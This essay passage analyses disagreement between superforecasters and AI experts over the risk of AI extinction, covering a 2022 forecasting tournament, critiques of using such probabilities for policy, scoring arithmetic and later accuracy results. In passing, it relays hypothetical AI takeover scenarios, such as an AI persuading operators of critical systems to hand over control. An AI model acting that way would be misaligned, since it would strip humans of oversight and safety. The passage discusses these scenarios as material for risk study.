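Rodriguez pressed Karger, because people who need a number have to defer to someone. Karger advised trying both groups' medians. If a policy is justified whenever the risk is above 0.2%, it is justified under either median. If it is justified only above 1%, the experts' 3% supports it and the superforecasters' 0.38% does not, and he would then treat the conclusion as uncertain. This is good advice for a researcher, who can publish both results, but someone who has to approve or reject the policy will be weighting the two groups, even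 if unintentionally.

When 80,000 Hours posted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader complained that it called a 2022 tournament "recent" and that the data were outdated and misleading. The reader preferred a 16.2% risk estimate from a survey by the research group AI Impacts. The complaint about the date was reasonable, but the survey's figure covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so much of the difference from the tournament's forecasts could come from asking a different question.

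### Rosenberg, Tetlock and the value of short-run results

Rosenberg and Tetlock were both co-authors on the 2024 study. The authors write that most of its short-term questions will have answers in 2030, and that these may give "early clues" about which side's methods work better. They also ask whether, and how much, the side that does better should be trusted about 2100, but they don't answer.

In the forum discussion, Rosenberg mostly defended the definitions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought that only about a quarter of the AI-takeover catastrophes he expected would meet the study's definition, because AI systems that seized control might well leave many people alive and the economy growing. Rosenberg answered that the institute had wanted a broader definition but couldn't find a satisfactory way to judge whether it had been met. The institute had also asked about the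 chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median was 1% among the sceptics and 32% in the other group. The sceptics' median was about eight times their forecast for existential catastrophe, but the gap between the groups was still huge.

Tetlock's earlier research partly supports both sides of the argument about long-range forecasts. One of the sceptics cited his "original view" that such forecasts are very unreliable. But Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Tetlock and others, which found that experts could beat simple extrapolation on some kinds of political question even 25 years ahead, though they were much less accurate at that range than over two years or less.

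Karger sounded less hopeful than the written study that early results would show whom to trust. He told Rodriguez it was "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of answers to show who was right. He guessed that the experts might do better on AI questions but that the overall results would be muddled. The institute's 2025 accuracy report did find the two groups about equally accurate overall. Karger also noted that the most and least worried participants in the tournament had made similar short-run forecasts.

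## Narayanan and Kapoor's case for relying on neither group, 2024

Two months before Karger's interview, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, a professor, and Sayash Kapoor, his doctoral student, drew a harsher conclusion from the same results. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they told governments to use neither the superforecasters' 0.38% nor the experts' 3%. They made the tournament their main example because they thought it was the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind, and a quick survey is unlikely to produce a usable number if months of paid argument couldn't.

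Narayanan and Kapoor object only to basing public policy on the forecasts. They don't mind researchers forecasting extinction, or companies using the forecasts for their own decisions. But a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning AI models that anyone can download and modify, owes those people a reason they could accept, they argue. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence, and they think people have stopped asking for it when the subject is AI.

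### Three ways to justify a probability

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases, by using a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for forecasts of AI extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no reference class, or set of similar past cases, suggested for AI helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. People have suggested extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Insurers have an easier task because they can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different class might change the answer by 20%. Politics is harder, but Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, could count as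 a failed negotiation or as a country leaving an international agreement.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that no event has a single correct reference class and that AI differs from other cases in degree. The problem for AI is mostly that the possible reference classes lead to very different estimates. If AI is like most new technologies, the chance that it kills everyone is close to zero, but if it is like the arrival of humans among large animals, the chance is high.

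A theory can yield a probability without past cases. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Asteroid forecasts combine theory with past cases. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computing power AGI would need, based on guesses about the human brain. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the AGI.

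In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses terrorism to show that plenty of data won't help much without a theory. Researchers had fitted a curve to the death tolls of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this seriously, because the curve holds over three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the curve bends down very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times lower.

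That leaves personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", and they use the tournament to show it.

### The spread of answers and the written reasons

After months of trying to persuade each other, an AI expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th still gave extinction forecasts that differed by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that the forecasters had no solid basis for their estimates. They add that a second tournament or different wording might have produced different numbers.

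The spread shows that many of the forecasters must be badly wrong, but their combined forecast could still be useful if some guessed too high and others too low. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most forecasters might share the same biases, which combining their forecasts wouldn't remove, a possibility that nothing in the tournament rules out.

Narayanan and Kapoor found the written rationales even more telling. Hardly anyone had used a quantitative model, especially for what would happen after powerful AI arrived. Some participants imagined an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Others imagined one cooling the planet to make computers run faster, and accidentally killing everyone. Another suggestion was that AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they think it gives the forecasters'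 hunches no more authority than anyone else's.

Ordinary-sounding rationales aren't enough reason to distrust a forecast. Superforecasters' reasons for expecting a ceasefire to hold may sound just as ordinary, but people still have grounds to trust those forecasts because similar ones have come true. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that people often can't explain their intuitions well. Their objection therefore depends largely on whether the forecasters' track records carry over to AI extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue next that they don't.

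### Two forecasters with nearly identical records

Narayanan and Kapoor make the familiar objections that AI extinction is unlike anything forecasters have been tested on and that nobody can score a forecast of it. They accept that reciprocal scoring can stand in for a distant outcome, but only if extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and forecasters have no easier way to guess one another's answers. The tournament's published medians now provide an easier way. Participants in a future tournament could start from those medians and adjust them slightly, and their forecasts would converge without anyone having learned anything.

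Narayanan and Kapoor's more original argument is that a forecaster's good record wouldn't reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F knows and reports every true probability. G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster, and they ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of the better score.

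One way to score forecasts is the logarithmic rule, under which a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.2%, and forecaster F says 0.2% while forecaster G says 1%. If the event doesn't happen, F scores 0.008 higher than G. If it does, F scores 1.6 lower. F scores slightly higher on average, but one event that happens cancels F's lead from 200 that don't.

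F and G give different answers only when the true probability is below 1%, which is the case for one question in a hundred. F's average lead on those questions is 0.0025, so its average lead over all questions is 0.000025. Luck moves each forecaster's score on a typical question by about 0.5, or 20,000 times F's lead. The number of questions needed grows with the square of that ratio, which is 400 million. That number doubles because luck affects both forecasters' scores, and giving F a 95% chance of finishing ahead multiplies it by another 2.7 (1.645²). Each forecaster would therefore have to answer about 2.2 billion questions.

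Narayanan and Kapoor say "on the order of a hundred million" because their calculation leaves out the constant factors. For the Brier score they say a trillion, but the fuller calculation gives about two trillion.

But these numbers depend on F and G answering different questions. In a tournament, everyone can answer the same ones. F and G would then get identical scores on 99% of them, and most of the luck would cancel. The remaining luck is about 200 times F's lead instead of 20,000 times, so the number of questions needed falls to 200² × 2.7, or about 108,000.

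| Questions the two forecasters answer | Needed with the logarithmic score | Needed with the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Different questions (with the constants included) | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| The same questions | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

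The shared-question figures are rough and probably somewhat low, because the result depends on very few events. Among 1,100 questions with probabilities below 1%, F expects five or six events to happen and G expects eleven. But about 100,000 shared questions is the right order of magnitude, and no tournament, including the 2022 one with its 172, has had nearly that many.

The last row of the table is less discouraging. An organiser who wanted to find people like G could ask only about rare events, and a thousand such questions would be a lot of work but possible.

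A gap as large as the one between the tournament's groups would be even easier to test. Suppose two people forecast 100 unrelated rare events, the first always saying 0.38% and the second always saying 3%. The first gets the better logarithmic score if at most one event happens; otherwise the second does. The first would have a 94% chance of scoring better if 0.38% were correct, and the second would have an 81% chance if 3% were correct.

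Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call the exaggeration of small risks "empirically undetectable". Ordinary forecasting records, the only ones superforecasters have, can't reveal it, but a special test could. That test would use events such as floods, assassinations and bank failures, and someone who judges those well might still judge AI extinction badly. The lack of events similar to AI extinction is a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic.

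### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published estimates are probably inflated. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and people who believe that can easily believe AI might end it. Among AI safety researchers, a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Forecasters overlap with effective altruists, so worry about AI may draw people into forecasting in the first place. This explanation fits the tournament's experts better than its superforecasters, far fewer of whom had been to an effective altruism meetup.

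The institute's public survey is better evidence that people can overstate small risks. As quoted by titotal, the median answer for extinction from AI alone fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the survey asked for odds instead of percentages. At least one of those answers must be far off, but the survey can't show which.

titotal also describes a way in which modesty produces high numbers. Someone called Ed knows nothing about volcanoes, and a friend asks him for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano erupts within 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his humility has made him wrong by a factor of 700.

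But other mistakes make forecasts too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. titotal thinks Silver probably ignored how closely the stages were connected, since a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones was also likely to survive the later ones. The superforecaster with twelve steps to extinction could have made the same mistake.

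Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring inflates forecasts. The logarithmic rule punishes a forecaster without limit for giving 0% to something that happens, so they say an unsure forecaster will rationally choose the high end of their range. This isn't quite right. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Her best answer under the rule is the average, 0.505%. That is far above 0.01%, but it is the correct probability given her beliefs, which imply that about one in 200 such events would happen. The tournament also didn't use this rule for its 2100 forecasts, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge when they discuss reciprocal scoring.

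Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary forecaster G doesn't resemble a typical superforecaster. G never gives a probability below 1%, while the superforecasters' median forecast for AI extinction was 0.38% and six of them answered exactly zero. Superforecasters might have a lower floor, such as 0.1%, and detecting it would take about 11 million shared questions instead of 110,000. But nobody has evidence that they have such a floor.

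Narayanan and Kapoor tell governments to rely on neither group, but they write that any weight should go to the superforecasters, because research has found that experts forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. They add that even the superforecasters' numbers "may be vast overestimates". Elsewhere they mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which they say is about a thousand times too high for that label. A thousandth of 15% is 0.015%, or one twenty-fifth of the superforecasters' median. They don't offer this figure as their own estimate, but it gives some idea of what they consider a low risk.

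The research Narayanan and Kapoor rely on is also weaker than they suggest. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had pointed out that the best-known comparison between superforecasters and experts gave the superforecasters an advantage, because an algorithm combined their forecasts while the experts traded in a prediction market with few participants. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well.

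Someone can consistently think that the forecasts are both unreliable and too high, but they would have to test the forecasts to know that the error runs in that direction. Nobody has tested them, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can. They also leave out the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they find those reasons less persuasive and think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That may be a good rule for governments, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller, so a reader who wants to know how worried to be still needs to hear the reasons on both sides.

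### Readers who preferred the superforecasters' figure

Others had sided more openly with the superforecasters, and not all of them were reassured. The blog post *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023) trusts superforecasters over experts because of their record, but still calls their totals for all causes "troublingly high". It also notes that both groups thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction. Someone can therefore believe the less worried group and still think AI deserves a lot of attention.

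In *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, a written conversation on LessWrong, one speaker would defer "quite a lot" to superforecasters, though not entirely. The other thought their numbers were absurdly low. He shared the worry that people can earn good short-range records by ignoring rare disasters. The first speaker agreed that this was a reason to defer a little less, but argued that a strong effect would make practised forecasters worse than beginners at long-range questions, which he found implausible.

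That reply shows only that superforecasters are probably better than beginners, but the choice here is between superforecasters and people who study AI. Practice at short-range questions could also make forecasters more accurate on average while teaching them to dismiss rare events.

The same speaker offered a reference class, though Narayanan and Kapoor would say none can exist. The research group AI Impacts had checked about 35 technologies for sudden breaks in the trend, and he recalled that only explosives had one, when nuclear weapons arrived. He noted that 1 in 35, or 2.9%, is close to the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe. But the first number is the chance that a technology improves much faster than before, and the second is the chance that AI kills more than 800 million people. Nuclear weapons broke the trend without killing that many, so the match is a coincidence. The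 other speaker objected that the answer also depends on what goes on the list. Breaks would look more common if it included, for example, the arrival of humans among other primates.

### Whether anyone can avoid using a probability

In the Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the host accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and can apply to a one-time event. This criticism mostly misses their point, because they say they largely agree that unique events can have probabilities. They object to how little evidence supports these particular ones.

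Hickman (2024) gave a better reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. She was a product manager at Metaculus and had previously worked for the institute, so she knew forecasting well and had reasons to defend it. She argued that everyone who recommends a policy has some idea of how likely the dangers are. When Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, she asks by how much.

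She argued that stating the numbers lets people see where they disagree. In her example, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of the risk from AI to one in a thousand if it happened. The second thinks there is an 80% chance of such an attack and would raise their risk estimate only to 10.2%.

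The first person's numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand puts today's risk at one in 100,000 or more, at least ten times the stated one in a million. Hickman seems not to have noticed, but the mistake helps her case, because nobody could have caught it if the person had said "extremely unlikely, but I'd worry more after a big cyberattack".

A reader who commented under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions, since if nobody knows the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Another reader, who put the risk at perhaps 1 in 10,000, used the alien example to argue against the essay. If reliable but vague information showed that aliens would reach Earth in 20 years, nobody could judge from past cases or theory how dangerous they were, but it would still be foolish to ignore them.

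Some legal scholars go further and defend precaution without a probability estimate. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, regulators facing an uncertain but potentially catastrophic technology can choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. The rule still depends partly on probability, because it applies only when the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial", and someone has to decide whether 0.38% or 0.015% is trivial.

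In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat their case against the probabilities and set out their alternative. They want governments to prefer policies that help whatever happens, such as early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and more research on risks. A government hardly needs to choose between the superforecasters and the experts to adopt these policies.

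But Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously recommend some policies that would help if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. One is to encourage companies to release models openly. Suppose this does 1 unit of good if AI is ordinary and 50 units of harm if it isn't. Then the policy is worth adopting only if the chance that AI isn't ordinary is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't give a figure, but anyone who recommends the policy has in effect judged that the chance is low enough, so Hickman is right about this kind of decision.

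A commenter under the 2024 essay argued that both sides face a difficulty because the risk depends on what people do about it. If everyone were certain that engineers would deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of an impact would be close to zero, but someone would still need to deflect the asteroids. With AI it is hard even to define doing nothing, since companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Two experts might both say 3%, one because she expects strict regulation and the other because he thinks regulation is unnecessary, and a government couldn't tell from the number alone which view it reflected.

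Hickman also argued that stated forecasts let people check who is usually right. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. By 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade, they had raised it to 70%. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a good example of successful forecasting, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts on this kind of question, since everyone knew the answer within months.

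Hickman suggested watching who is repeatedly surprised by the pace of AI progress and trusting them less when they call the technology hype. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, but warn that a system can pass an exam without being able to do the job the exam is meant to test for.

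## What each side took from the first resolved questions

Hickman proposed trusting people less if AI keeps surprising them, a test that requires forecasts with known outcomes. The tournament's first such results came in September 2025, when the institute published its study of the 38 questions that had been resolved by the middle of that year. Both sides could find support in the study, because the superforecasters had done much worse than the experts on AI benchmarks, but the two groups had done about equally well over all the questions.

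### What the groups had expected

Four of the questions were about AI systems taking tests. MATH is a set of competition problems for school students, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute worked out how much probability each group had given to the results that occurred:

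| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts were surprised too, but they had given the actual results about two and a half times as much probability.

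By contrast, both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000.

In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. A defender of the superforecasters could say that specialists always expect fast progress in their own field, and that AI happened to be the field where it occurred. Two fields aren't enough to establish that. The criticism also fits the AI experts poorly, because even their forecasts for AI were too low.

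Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the median participant and one at the 57th percentile. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

But members of both groups typically failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

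Applying the no-change rule to the question about 2100 means forecasting that humanity will survive. That forecast would earn an excellent score in any year before an extinction, whether the true risk was 0.38% or 3%.

The institute also found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. It concluded that accuracy so far gives "limited evidence" about whose long-term estimates deserve more trust.

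This finding is weaker than it may look. Many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so someone who understood AI well but knew little about hydrogen would get a mediocre score. Even with all 169 participants, a true correlation of 0.1 would usually go undetected. The study shows only that accuracy on these questions can't yet be used to choose between the groups, not that accuracy is unrelated to forecasts of AI risk.

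In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the think tank RAND similarly complain that the whole field has too few resolved forecasts to tell how well calibrated anyone is. They add that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often disagree greatly about timelines and risk. Future Perfect, a newsletter from the news site Vox, described one such disagreement, from a conversation between the AI researcher François Chollet and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Chollet had come to expect AGI sooner because he thought researchers were overcoming the main obstacles. Patel had become more pessimistic because models still couldn't learn on the job the way people do.

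### How much four surprises should count

Readers can use the last column of the table to estimate roughly how far to favour the experts. If one forecaster gave a 20% chance to something that happened and another gave it 10%, a reader who had trusted them equally should now favour the first by two to one, because the first considered the outcome twice as likely.

If the results are independent, their ratios can be multiplied. For the four AI questions, 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 is about 65. The experts' probabilities imply a 1 in 500 chance of all four results occurring together, and the superforecasters' imply about 1 in 32,000. A reader who started out thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would end up 98% sure that the experts had the more accurate view.

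But the results weren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, and that improvement raised the scores on all four tests. If the superforecasters made a single mistake about the pace of AI, the four results together count for about as much as one row of the table, a ratio between 2 and 4. At the average of 2.5, the reader would be 72% sure of the experts, which is a modest preference.

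The true figure is probably somewhat above 4, since doing well on a reading test and winning an Olympiad medal aren't exactly the same achievement, but it is probably much nearer to 4 than to 65. The missed forecast of training costs that Alexander noticed in 2023 doesn't add much either, because spending on computers is one reason the test scores rose.

The difference between the ratios matters little to a reader who relies only on the two groups' extinction forecasts. Weighting 0.38% and the experts' 3% equally gives 1.7%. Weighting them 2.5 to 1 in the experts' favor gives 2.3%, and 65 to 1 gives just under 3%. However decisively the experts won on the benchmarks, giving their forecast more weight can't raise this reader's estimate above 3%.

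Someone could argue that both groups underestimated AI, and that the risk is therefore higher than even the experts estimated. Karger had warned in 2024 that both groups might be wrong in the same direction. But this argument, like the ratios, assumes that people who were wrong about the speed of AI were wrong about its danger for the same reason.

That assumption is the weakest part of the inference. Benchmarks measure how capable a model is, but not whether a much more capable one would kill everybody. The groups disagreed about that as well. When both assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was still six times higher. A superforecaster who admitted to having been completely wrong about the pace of AI could therefore move to 1% and still be well below the experts.

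The next large batch of questions, due in 2030, includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The groups differ more sharply on this question, with the superforecasters giving it 1% and the experts 9%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which would be very weak evidence that their forecast was better.

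### A survey that separated speed from danger

Shortly before the accuracy study came out, METR (2025) published a pilot survey it had run with the institute. They asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what would happen if AI systems took over much of the work of AI research. The survey had separate questions about the pace of progress and its effects on society, so it shows more clearly than the benchmarks where the two groups disagree.

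The question about pace was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would advance as far as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured the advance in "effective compute", which counts both greater computing power and better methods. If a company uses twice the computing power and its new methods need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold.

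The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When participants had to assume that AI systems were outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The assumption reduced the gap between the two groups' forecasts about speed from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

The superforecasters and the experts disagreed about the effects. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a year in which the world's energy use doubled. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all four, and the experts' were above 18%. When they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, both groups raised their forecasts by about the same proportion, so the gap remained. Most experts thought such an acceleration implied AGI and that AGI would transform the world's use of energy. The superforecasters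 disagreed among themselves about whether it implied AGI, and they expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

METR calls these results only suggestive, and a survey of 18 people is too small to show more. The experts had experience forecasting AI progress but were not a representative sample of AI researchers. Still, the pattern matches the institute's survey after the tournament. Faster progress would bring the superforecasters closer to the experts on when powerful AI will arrive but leave them far apart on its effects.

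### The argument over 0.15%

In the full write-up of the survey, the superforecasters' median for the risk of extinction by 2100 was 0.15%, less than half the 0.38% from the tournament. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user asked people who work on AI safety whether this gave them pause, since prominent figures in the field usually put the risk at 10% or more, and sometimes at 90%.

The figure came from ten people who, according to a footnote, gave an "intuitive impression" of the risk instead of a detailed forecast. Because the earlier figure came from 88 people who had spent months on the tournament, the comparison does not show that superforecasters had become less worried since 2022.

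One forum member agreed that the number wasn't a real forecast but thought it still needed explaining, because it fitted the superforecasters' other answers. He attributed this to superforecasters starting from historical trends, while people in AI safety start from what is physically possible. Starting from trends usually works, and many experts do it badly, which is why superforecasters tend to beat them. But it had worked poorly on AI because progress had sped up. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold medal had been 2035, ten years too late.

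He illustrated the two ways of thinking with the question of whether energy use would double in a single year before 2045. The superforecasters put this at 0.35%, mainly because they thought nobody could build power stations that quickly. His own estimate was closer to 50%. He imagined robots in space turning asteroids into solar panels and more robots, and calculated that they would need to be only about 0.1% efficient to double their energy supply within a year. He added that energy use would rise by a factor of about 10¹⁵ before people had used all the energy in the solar system, and growth would have to stay slow throughout that rise to avoid ever doubling in a year.

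That factor is about 50 doublings, so on his assumptions the slow route would take at least 50 years. This is a decent argument that energy use will double in a year at some point, if people or machines ever expand across the solar system. It has less bearing on the deadline, because the superforecasters were asked about the next 20 years, and someone would first have to build a robot that can mine an asteroid before its efficiency mattered.

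The user who had asked the question called the record of mistakes on AI "certainly a very relevant argument" against moving too far toward the superforecasters. But he doubted the excuse that extinction has no good precedents. He pointed out that superforecasters are supposed to find sensible methods for hard questions, and that AI extinction is not the only hard question they have faced.

This is fair but incomplete. Superforecasters earned that reputation on questions with known answers, and the Olympiad forecast is one of the few AI forecasts that anyone has been able to check. The user had also asked whether anyone kept a record of such predictions. A few days later he added a link to the institute's new study.

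Another forum member thought 0.15% was frightening enough to justify spending more on the problem than the world does. The user agreed that it sounded scary, but said it might be low enough to make one consider the costs of delaying technological progress. The low forecast had led the forum's regulars to discuss how much to give up to reduce the risk, rather than whether to worry about it.

### Forecasts made after ChatGPT

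Superforecasters could excuse their misses in the 2022 tournament by pointing out that forecasting closed a month before ChatGPT appeared. That excuse doesn't apply to the forecasts that Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). They covered the previous 18 months, and many came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public that the institute began in 2025 and that Todd had joined. None were tournament forecasts, and the superforecasters weren't necessarily the same people.

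Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, Todd predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

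Todd says his forecasts missed because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether this would last, so he guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Both errors come from extending a trend cautiously, and superforecasters probably made similar ones.

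These results strengthen the case that superforecasters underestimate AI progress, because repeating the mistake after seeing ChatGPT is worse than making it once. The experts' forecasts were not very good either. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open mathematics problem. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

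Some groups' forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI, a research organisation, checked another survey's forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks. The survey's respondents expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Their largest miss was on a test of hacking ability, where they expected 62% and the best model got 82%. Most forecasters on Todd's list, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

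That last result matters for the argument about extinction because the sceptics in the tournament had often said that society would adopt AI slowly even if the technology moved fast. So far they have been mostly right about the economy, although they were wrong about the technology.

Todd's ranking also shows how odd it would be to choose whom to believe about extinction by their record on AI progress. The company leaders were the most accurate about its speed, but few people would conclude that readers should therefore accept whatever those leaders say about the risks of their own products.

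Nardo (2026) makes a more general version of this point from the worried side in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Some forecasters earned a reputation by extending graphs of AI capability and taking the results seriously. Nardo thinks the future now depends more on politics, the economy and culture, which the same people have been worse at predicting. Her main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would turn into agents, and came close on the size of the largest training run of 2024. But he wrongly predicted that the internet would split into separate ideological networks.

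Whether AI kills everyone depends on both technical progress and politics. Forecasting how capable the systems become is partly a matter of extrapolating trends, but forecasting whether governments will react in time, or hand weapons over to machines, takes political judgment. An expert who beat the superforecasters on the MATH and MMLU benchmark questions has shown skill only at forecasting technical progress.

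### Superforecasters in 2026

By 2026 the superforecasters had largely come to agree with the experts about how fast AI would advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. Both groups gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that would happen, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

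An 80% chance of AGI, with a 50% chance that it comes by 2047 if it comes at all, implies about a 40% chance by 2047. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the tournament had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, and the AI experts 46%. The comparison is loose because the definitions differ and only five experts answered the earlier question, but it looks as if the superforecasters' probability roughly doubled while the experts' hardly changed.

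The panel offers more direct evidence that views changed, because some members answered the same question nine months apart. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap between them by about half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in an earlier round of the panel, the two groups already forecast similar progress on most questions, and the experts expected more progress where the groups differed.

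Even the revised forecasts soon looked too low. The superforecasters' median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model with the same success rate on tasks that take 3 hours and 6 minutes.

If superforecasters gave 0.38% mainly because they expected AI to progress slowly, they should now be much more worried about extinction. Nobody seems to have asked a large group of them again. The closest thing to a newer estimate is the 0.15% from August 2025, which predates most of this change of mind.

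The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes forecasts of smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median expert gave 62%. So superforecasters generally don't think AI is harmless, and they were more worried than the experts on this question. But the 2022 disagreement was about events 16 million times as deadly as one that kills 50 people.

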